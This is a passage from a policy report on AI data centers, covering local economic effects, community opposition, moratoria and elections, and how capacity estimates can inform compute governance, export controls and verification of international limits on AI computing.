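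Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. The Louisiana figure covers people working at the site. The Brazilian study uses an input-output model, which follows a company's spending through its suppliers and their workers' wages. Such models count every job the spending supports, even if the workers would otherwise have had other jobs, so they overstate the number of new jobs.

JLARC's estimate that data centers contribute 74,000 jobs to Virginia's economy has the same limitation, and most of those jobs depend on continued construction. The $928 million in tax savings comes to about $12,500 per job per year. If a quarter of the jobs depended on the exemption, each of those would cost about $50,000 a year.

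Researchers can better measure what a project added by comparing counties that got one with similar counties that did not. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar did this in 2020 for large subsidized projects in many industries. They found that employment rose in the winning company's industry, but found little evidence of wider job growth in the county. Economists have only recently begun to apply such methods to data centers. The effects of data centers may well be smaller, since they have few permanent workers and buy most of their equipment from outside the county.

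*Data Centers* argues that on-site jobs are the wrong test of a data center's value, because computing supports work in the rest of the economy. This is a fair reason to build data centers somewhere, but a weaker reason for a particular town to accept one. Most people who use the computing have jobs elsewhere and would keep them if the site were two counties away.

### House prices

Researchers at George Mason University examined 2023 home sales in Northern Virginia and found that, after adjusting for differences between the homes, houses closer to data centers tended to sell for more. This is evidence against a general collapse in prices. But data centers also cluster near highways, offices and fast network connections, which can raise house prices on their own, and sales from one year cannot show how prices in a neighborhood changed after a data center opened.

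By contrast, residents near xAI's turbines in Southaven claim in their lawsuit over noise that their homes have lost value. Both claims could be right, because a regional average can hide losses on the few streets beside a loud site. Such an average is also weak evidence about a town with no existing industry. A convincing study would follow prices at several distances from each site, before and after the announcement and the opening, and compare them with prices in similar neighborhoods elsewhere.

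Land zoned for data centers in Loudoun has sold for several million dollars an acre. Owners who can sell may become rich, while neighbors whose land stays residential have to live with the noise.

### Why people support or oppose a project

Local officials who support data centers mainly want revenue that does not come from homeowners. In October 2024, supervisors in Powhatan County, Virginia, voted three to two to approve a 300 MW project, which supporters expected to reduce the county's dependence on residential property tax. Because new houses bring pupils and traffic, a county can lose money on a subdivision but make money on a data center on the same land. Construction unions want the work, and farmers near retirement may want the right to sell their land. Supporters also point out that residents use online services every day and that the computers have to be somewhere. Nationally, many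 see domestic computing capacity as an economic and military advantage.

Opponents doubt that the revenue will make up for higher electricity bills, noise and the loss of farmland. They also object to tax breaks for some of the world's richest companies and to secret negotiations. An analysis of press reports found that water came up in more than 40% of disputes in 2025, more often than energy use or electricity prices (cited in Gutierrez 2026, *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, a study for the climate company Carbon Direct). Some opponents also dislike AI itself, and better cooling or a larger tax payment would not change their minds.

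Politicians from both parties have opposed data-center projects. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* reviewed statements by politicians in districts where developers were considering projects larger than 50 MW. Of those who publicly opposed the projects, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. Republicans more often cited tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats more often cited environmental harm.

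### Counting blocked and delayed projects

Data Center Watch, the most widely quoted tracker of opposition, is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company. It searches local news, government filings, petitions and social media, and sells its detailed reports. It counts a project as blocked if local officials deny it or the developer withdraws it because of opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval.

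The other main tracker belongs to Carbon Direct, since renamed Relae. Gutierrez counts AI projects, generally of at least 100 MW, that opposition has canceled or stalled.

| Tracker and period | What it counts | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, two years to March 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch, January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
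| Data Center Watch, April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Carbon Direct, January 2024–May 2026 | Canceled, withdrawn or stalled | 46 | $137–172 billion |
| Relae, July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The two 2026 figures from Data Center Watch come from its *Q1 2026* (2026) report and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives Relae's latest count as seven formal denials, four zoning bans and five withdrawals. Relae counted seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts the total since 2024 at $271 million, which must be a mistake for billion.

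Adding the rows would count many projects twice and combine projects that have ended with projects that are only late. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* made the second mistake in its headline, which described the "blocked or delayed" projects as "successfully blocked". Data Center Watch's early list of delayed projects includes a Fort Worth campus that had won its zoning vote but still needed a site plan. Axios reports that the research firm Sightline had only nine canceled projects in its database in February 2026. Carbon Direct counted 25 projects canceled or stalled in 2025 alone.

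The dollar values are less reliable than the number of projects. One $14 billion proposal in Arizona makes up 78% of the $18 billion that Data Center Watch first classed as blocked. The developer, Tract, withdrew it and announced a similar project nearby a few months later, with the mayor's support. By contrast, Gutierrez lists an Amazon campus in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, which is only the cost of the land.

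Delayed projects can later be cancelled. Data Center Watch listed the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway, beside a Civil War battlefield in Virginia, as delayed in 2025. QTS, one of its two developers, abandoned the project in July 2026 after protests and lawsuits, according to S&P Global. If Relae included the whole project in its latest count, the project would make up 39% of the $64 billion.

These totals don't measure how much less computing capacity the country will have. Even before the backlash, about a third of planned data centers never went ahead, so some of the blocked projects would have failed anyway, and others will move. Data Center Watch warns that power supply and market conditions also cause delays. The counts can also be too low. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local and state governments adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a project, and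 lists of cancellations don't include developers who stay away as a result.

Data Center Watch counted 396 data-center opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 a few months later, according to Fortune (2026), but only 843 by mid-2026. Its definition is broad and includes groups that oppose related power lines or campaign for stricter rules.

Gutierrez also found that the median household income within three miles of the 46 projects was about $82,000, slightly above the national $77,000. Only two of the areas ranked in the top fifth of the country for low-income residents, compared with about nine expected in a random selection. Gutierrez concludes that poorer communities are less able to stop projects. That may be true, but the study has no comparison group of approved projects, and poor areas would also have few cancellations if developers proposed few data centers there.

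### Polls and moratoria

Poll results depend heavily on whether the question mentions AI, the respondent's own area or a cost. Gallup found in March 2026 that about 70% of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their area. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a lower figure for a similar question. In a June 2025 poll, only 14% said they would support a local data center built for AI, but the rest may include undecided people as well as opponents. Data Center Watch cites a survey in which most people supported building data centers in general but were skeptical of projects in their own communities.

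Support for a new local data center would fall by half if it added $10 to monthly energy bills, according to a Politico poll reported by Uptime Institute (2026). This suggests that many supporters are not firmly committed. The poll does not show how people would respond if the project also cut their property tax by $10 a month.

A moratorium is a temporary halt on permits or applications, usually to give officials time to write rules. New York introduced the first statewide one on July 14, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul's order pauses certain state environmental permits for up to a year for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas announced a halt to new approvals until the state finishes auditing requests for grid connections. Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it. By July, lawmakers in 14 states besides New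 York had considered bills to ban or delay new data centers, and six of the bills had failed.

Local halts are more common, but there is no complete official list. Seattle adopted a one-year moratorium in June, and Cleveland later paused new standalone data centers. In Monterey Park, California, about 90% of voters supported a permanent ban. These measures differ in the size of data center they cover and in whether they affect projects already under review, so counting them gives little indication of how much construction they prevent.

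### The November 2026 elections

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Williams (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* that supporters of restrictions won all but one. Ruddock counts thirteen states with data-center votes, perhaps because she includes other kinds of measures. In Ohio, ten cities and villages changed their charters to restrict large data centers, several with more than 70% of the vote.

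The results are strong evidence of opposition in those towns, but they do not represent the whole country, because measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have already organized.

Data centers were also an issue in races for higher office. Democrats won control of Georgia's utility commission after campaigns about electricity bills, and the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in data-center construction. Political groups linked to the AI industry spent millions of dollars with little apparent success. But Ruddock notes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and voters were also concerned about the cost of living and the Trump administration. In rural counties, local data centers had a mixed effect on voting, according to a Daily Yonder article summarized by Planetizen.

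### From application to withdrawal in Indianapolis

Google's Project Flo shows how a dispute can develop. In early 2025, Deep Meadow Ventures applied to rezone 468 acres in Franklin Township, on the semi-rural edge of Indianapolis, for a data center costing about $1 billion. Residents could see the location and proposed use in the application, but they did not know for nearly six months that the company belonged to Google.

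A resident's public-records request led Farrah Anderson, a reporter at the public broadcaster WFYI, to investigate, and on July 1 Anderson identified Google as the owner. Opposition then grew among Republicans and Democrats. When the city's development commission voted in August, the crowd chanted "Sellouts!" In September, Google withdrew minutes before the city council's decisive vote. Withdrawing allowed it to reapply after three months instead of the year it would have had to wait after a denial.

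Gutierrez concludes that the way Google handled disclosure, rather than the project's merits, determined the outcome. Secrecy gave opponents a powerful argument, and the timing is consistent with this conclusion. But residents also objected to the loss of farmland and to the demand for water and energy, and they might have defeated the project even if Google had put its name on the application. Companies have also used code names and new subsidiaries for data centers that were built, so a study of failed projects alone cannot show that secrecy makes failure more likely.

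In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, the developer Balico met with county staff in closed sessions for months to discuss a data center and a 3,500 MW gas plant before filing anything in public. Three days before the vote in April 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, released a Harvard estimate that the plant's pollution would cause $625 million in health costs. Residents, who learned this from the project's opponents rather than from Balico, cited the estimate repeatedly at the hearing. The county board refused to let Balico withdraw, then rejected the rezoning by six votes to one. This prevented Balico from quickly trying again, an option Google had kept open in Indianapolis.

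Even after a data center is approved, the approval may be overturned. Warrenton's council approved Amazon's data center by four votes to three in February 2023. Voters later replaced the members who had supported it, the new council reversed the decision, and a court ruled the permit illegal.

### Community benefit agreements

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer makes promises to residents, usually in return for their support. Local groups may sign it directly, or a town may negotiate on their behalf. The developer might pay into a school fund or for a new water main, hire local workers, or limit noise at night. The agreement can cover harms that zoning rules miss and direct money to the nearest neighborhoods, while ordinary tax revenue goes to the whole county.

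The value of the promises depends on how well they can be enforced. A useful contract sets amounts and deadlines, specifies who can sue, and binds any later owner of the site. Memphis had no such contract when xAI stopped building the wastewater plant it had promised.

An agreement can also weaken a community's position if a few groups sign early in exchange for money that mostly benefits them. Residents who want no data center may see any payment as a bribe. If the town has already waived most of the property tax, the developer may be returning only a small part of what it saved.

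Gutierrez recommends designing benefits before a company chooses a site, because offers made during a permit fight look like concessions under pressure. The advice is sensible, but we can't test it with Carbon Direct's data because every project in the dataset was canceled or stalled. No published evaluation appears to have compared towns that signed agreements for data centers with similar towns that did not. Towns could make such a comparison possible by publishing the contracts and reporting each year how much the developer paid, how many local people it hired and whether it met the noise limits.

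## Using capacity estimates in national compute governance

A town voting on a data center needs facts about one site. National governments may want facts about every large site, including those abroad, because training and running the most capable AI models takes so much computing power. Policies that track or restrict computing power to influence AI development are known as compute governance. They need different facts depending on their purpose:

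| Purpose | What a government must know | What outside estimates supply |
|---|---|---|
| Plan grids and sites | Power, location, opening date | All three, with sizable errors |
| Enforce export controls | Chips, their owner and the owner's customers | Owners at most sites, inferred chips, few customers |
| Apply safety rules to the largest developers | How much computing each developer uses, and for which models | Computing per site, with many users guessed |
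| Check an international limit on AI | Every site above the limit, its chips and their purpose | Location and rough size of large sites |

Outside estimates suit the first purpose best, because they are mainly estimates of power.

### Power as a stand-in for computing capacity

Because power is easier to observe than chips, it is tempting to write rules in megawatts. Google's Omaha campus shows the problem. Epoch AI estimates that it has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028:

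199,000 ÷ 237 MW ≈ 840 H100-equivalents per MW

904,000 ÷ 395 MW ≈ 2,290 H100-equivalents per MW

Power would grow by a factor of 1.7 and computing by a factor of 4.5, so each megawatt would support 2.7 times as much computing. This campus average understates the change because the older buildings keep their old chips in the projection. Each of the five buildings has 79 MW of IT power, so the computing each one adds can be compared directly. The last column of the table gives the IT power needed for about 50,500 H100-equivalents, the size at which a 2023 US order required companies to report a cluster.

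| Building | Opening | H100-equivalents added | Per MW | Power needed for 50,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 40,000 | 510 | 100 MW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 48,000 | 610 | 83 MW |
| 3 | June 2026 | 111,000 | 1,400 | 36 MW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 3,850 | 13 MW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 5,080 | 10 MW |

Computing per unit of power nearly tripled between the first building and the third. The fifth would hold ten times as much computing as the first on the same power, but that projection is shaky. Google had not started either of the last two buildings as of May 2026, and Epoch AI expects them only because the land is cleared.

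The largest sites show a similar trend. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Together these rates imply that computing per megawatt doubles about every 23 months:

1 ÷ (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23 months

A threshold written in megawatts allows more computing each year as data centers fit more computing capacity into each megawatt. A 100 MW limit would have allowed about 51,000 H100-equivalents at the density of Omaha's first building, and would allow 508,000 at the density of its fifth. To hold the permitted computing constant, a regulator would have to halve the limit roughly every two years. A company could also multiply an existing building's computing capacity by replacing its chips, with no change in power. A megawatt limit would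 also cover ordinary data centers that have no accelerators.

Power is more useful as a first filter. A regulator could ask every site above 10 or 20 MW what chips it holds, then apply the legal threshold to the amount of computing. That threshold would need updating too, since developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

### Programs that choose sites

Megawatts are a better measure when a government wants to get data centers built, because the grid connection is often the hardest thing to obtain. The UK announced its AI Growth Zones in January 2025, offering faster planning decisions and help with power. It sought sites that could reach at least 500 MW by 2030. A US executive order from July 2025 speeds up federal permits for AI data centers that add more than 100 MW of load. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has proposed "Special Compute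 Zones", where federal agencies would coordinate the rapid construction of AI clusters of at least 5 GW.

A power target is a poor guide to how much AI a country will be able to run. If all 500 MW of a zone's capacity were IT power, the zone could hold from about 250,000 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the densities in the Omaha table.

China set a target, measured in computing capacity, for its Eastern Data, Western Compute program, which moves data centers inland. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national goal for 2025 as 300 exaFLOPS (300 billion billion calculations a second) in 32-bit arithmetic. Such targets are ambiguous because a chip's speed depends on the number format it uses. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, but nearly 500 trillion in a less precise format that Nvidia designed for AI. The goal could therefore equal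 about 4.5 million H100s or about 600,000, depending on which format is counted.

### Which countries and companies have the computing power

Comparisons of the United States and China depend heavily on the unit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* compares how much electricity the two countries' data centers used in 2024. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares data-center capacity, using SemiAnalysis's commercial lists of more than 5,000 facilities outside China and 1,000 inside it. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, compare computing power.

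| Measure | United States | China | US figure as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, all data centers, 2024 | 184–231 TWh | 140 TWh | 1.3–1.7 |
| Capacity, all data centers, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | about 2.3 |
| Computing, Freedom Frequency | – | – | about 7 |
| AI computing, Parrack | – | – | about 9 |

A government that judged the AI race by electricity would overestimate how close the two countries are, because the power figures include data centers that do no AI work and Chinese chips do less computing per megawatt. The Chinese figures are also poor. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15, partly because ByteDance, the largest tenant, is private and several large landlords have never listed on a stock exchange.

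No public database of individual sites is complete enough to establish each country's share of AI computing capacity. In September, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 44% of the world's capacity, and only three of its 86 sites were in China. Epoch AI also keeps an older list of more than 500 GPU clusters. In 2025, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing on that list and China 15%. But the list covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, and Chinese owners had become more secretive.

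Many countries have hardly any AI computing to govern. Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at the Oxford Internet Institute found that the major public cloud companies offered AI accelerators in just over 30 countries in 2025. Some other countries have AI chips in private or government clusters, which the study leaves out. A country that hosts a foreign company's data center may still have little control over it, since the owner can decide who uses the chips and the US government can restrict new supplies.

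Figures for individual companies are rarer still. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which uses 2025 spending data, estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If Google's share and China's 15% were both right, Google would have roughly as much computing power as all of China. AI Futures Project argues that the amount available to a single project matters most, so China could narrow its disadvantage by pooling computing power now spread across many companies. A developer's total also matters more to a safety regulator than the size of any one site, but that total includes rented chips, which can seldom be attributed with confidence from site records.

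### What Huawei's Horinger site reveals

China publishes few permits, so outsiders studying its data centers have to rely mainly on satellite images and scattered public documents. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus buildings look nearly identical, but those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers. Cottier and Bye concluded that the northern buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out of their estimate.

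The cooling equipment at the other four completed buildings could support 286 MW of IT power. Epoch AI multiplied this by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, to get about 216 MW. Three of the buildings were running by August, with an estimated 170 MW, and the fourth should open in December.

Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that the three running buildings hold 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much computing power.

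The gap in power is smaller. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 946 MW in June, or 5.6 times Horinger's 170 MW, though Colossus 2 may have grown since. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with 840 at Omaha, and Epoch AI projects that Horinger's figure will fall. A sixth building there, planned for 2028, would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 270 per megawatt. Regulators therefore cannot use one worldwide conversion factor to correct for better chips. Part of the projected fall may come from the unit, since H100-equivalents measure only peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic and would not reflect an improvement in memory.

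Horinger suggests that China lacks chips more than it lacks buildings or electricity. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese developers routinely finish 100 MW facilities in under a year. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, these equal about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of the computing power at Colossus 2 alone. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In a longer report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI concludes that making more memory in China will not be enough to close the gap in chip volume.

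The site is less useful as a guide to the national gap. Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so it is among the largest there. But a comparison of each country's largest sites reflects how concentrated its chips are as well as how many it has. The images also don't show what is in the racks. The researchers assumed that Huawei filled its own buildings with its own chips, which is reasonable, but the same assumption would be much less reasonable for a data center that ByteDance rents.

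### Chips that national totals miss

China also gets computing from foreign chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The power figure again leaves the amount of computing very uncertain. If 1.5 GW is the IT power of H100 servers, it means about 1 million chips, but it could mean twice as much computing if the chips are from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Either amount would exceed the 690,000 H100-equivalents of all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March.

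Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts their use of foreign clouds at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese cloud companies to be leasing nearly 4 GW of data-center capacity overseas by 2029, about twice as much as in 2026. Those forecasts came before the US tightened its rules in November. A census of chips by location counts a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian even if a Chinese company is renting it to train a model.

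### The reporting rule that the US revoked

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told companies to report large computing clusters to the Commerce Department, including their location and total computing power. Until the department set its own definition, the rule covered machines in one data center that were linked at more than 100 gigabits a second and had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI:

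10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for one H100) ≈ 50,500 H100s

This calculation uses the H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Reaching the same threshold in 16-bit arithmetic would take about 101,000 chips, so even a rule that sets its threshold in computing power needs to specify the precision of the arithmetic.

The order was better designed for tracking AI than a limit in megawatts, and it relied on the owner's records instead of an outsider's estimate. But a company could get around the threshold by connecting two campuses that were each just below it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized a proposed rule for quarterly reports.

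Developers also had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that California adopted in its 2025 AI safety law. Knowing the size of a site shows only whether a company *could* train such a model there. Horinger's running buildings have a peak of 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate for training, they would reach the threshold in less than three weeks:

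10²⁶ ÷ (1.6 × 10²⁰ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 million seconds ≈ 18 days

A site that size could train many such models in a year, or none. The developer's own training records would show which.

### Export controls that follow the customer

Since October 2022 the US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls. In January 2026 it began to consider sales of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, to China case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must meet conditions that include checks on customers and safeguards against misuse through remote access. In guidance dated May 31, BIS (2026) confirmed that chips for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China need a license even if they go to another country.

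A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, extends the controls to rented computing. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop customers from getting around shipment limits by using data centers in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

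The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, a unit that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

These GPUs would need about 1.1 MW of IT power, assuming 1.275 kW per GPU and Epoch AI's factor of 1.14 for other equipment. In the United States, Epoch AI looks for sites that will have roughly 100 MW or more. A customer's share of a building could therefore trigger the rule even if it were about 90 times smaller than the sites in the best public database.

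The limit applies to the computing that Chinese customers receive, so an estimate of a site's size cannot show whether the limit has been crossed. The exporter and the data center need to know who the customers are and who owns them. The rule also adds up the computing of linked data centers that share work, and it covers chips that an operator later switches to a restricted customer. Data centers that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Separately, the rule requires licenses for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain US-owned operations.

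Capacity estimates could still help BIS decide where to look. Suppose an exporter's records show 100,000 H100s going to a campus in Malaysia. The chips would need about 145 MW of IT power, so if the campus had only enough cooling for 50 MW, many of them would have to be elsewhere. More cooling than the recorded chips need would be weaker evidence of a violation, because developers often build ahead of demand.

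RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have more effect on a country's whole AI industry than on any single training run. If so, one impressive Chinese model or large Chinese data center does not show that the controls have failed. Better evidence would be a reliable estimate of China's total computing capacity, including smuggled and rented chips, but outsiders are poorly placed to produce one.

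### Checking an international limit

Governments might someday agree to limit the largest AI data centers or training runs, and each would want to know whether the others were complying. The Federation of American Scientists report argues that satellite images could provide one independent check. Large campuses are hard to hide because they need land, cooling and a lot of power. Even the fastest take many months to build, so new images every few months would probably reveal a new campus before it opened. The Horinger study also shows that analysts can examine a site without help from the host government.

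Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking computing power, because analysts struggle to tell from them how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they draw. The Federation's analyst agrees that satellites cannot see chips but considers them useful for checking construction and making broad capacity estimates. Both positions fit the evidence from Horinger, where Cottier and Bye identified the buildings likely to hold AI servers, but their estimate of the computing power inside could be off by a factor of two.

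Small sites are a bigger problem for verification. The Federation's analyst concentrated on data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW because smaller ones are harder to recognize from above. The amount of computing that fits below that size keeps growing. A 10 MW site would hold about 5,000 H100-equivalents at the density of Omaha's first building and more than 50,000 at the density projected for its fifth. The larger number would meet the threshold in the 2023 order. A government that wanted to evade a limit could spread its chips over dozens of such sites. A training run across them would be slower and harder than one on a single campus, but the government might accept that to avoid detection.

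Conversely, a large site in a database may not be a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* page groups buildings that are usually less than 10 km apart and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network connects them. Regulators enforcing a limit on training runs would need to distinguish between a campus that trains one model and one of the same size that serves thousands of customers. Outsiders cannot reliably do that from images, or even identify the main user. According to Everlyn and colleagues, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's delivered data-center capacity and rents nearly all of it, so the buildings it uses will often carry another company's name.

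A workable agreement would probably begin with each country declaring its large sites and the chips in them. Analysts would search satellite images for campuses missing from the list, and inspectors would visit a sample of sites. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save snapshots of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the training run. The snapshots would give direct evidence of what the chips are used for, but checking them requires access that companies and militaries would be reluctant to grant.

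Inspectors would also need production and sales records to find chips at small sites. Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger had used about 11% of the Ascend 910Cs that Huawei had sold, which would leave about 89% still to be accounted for.
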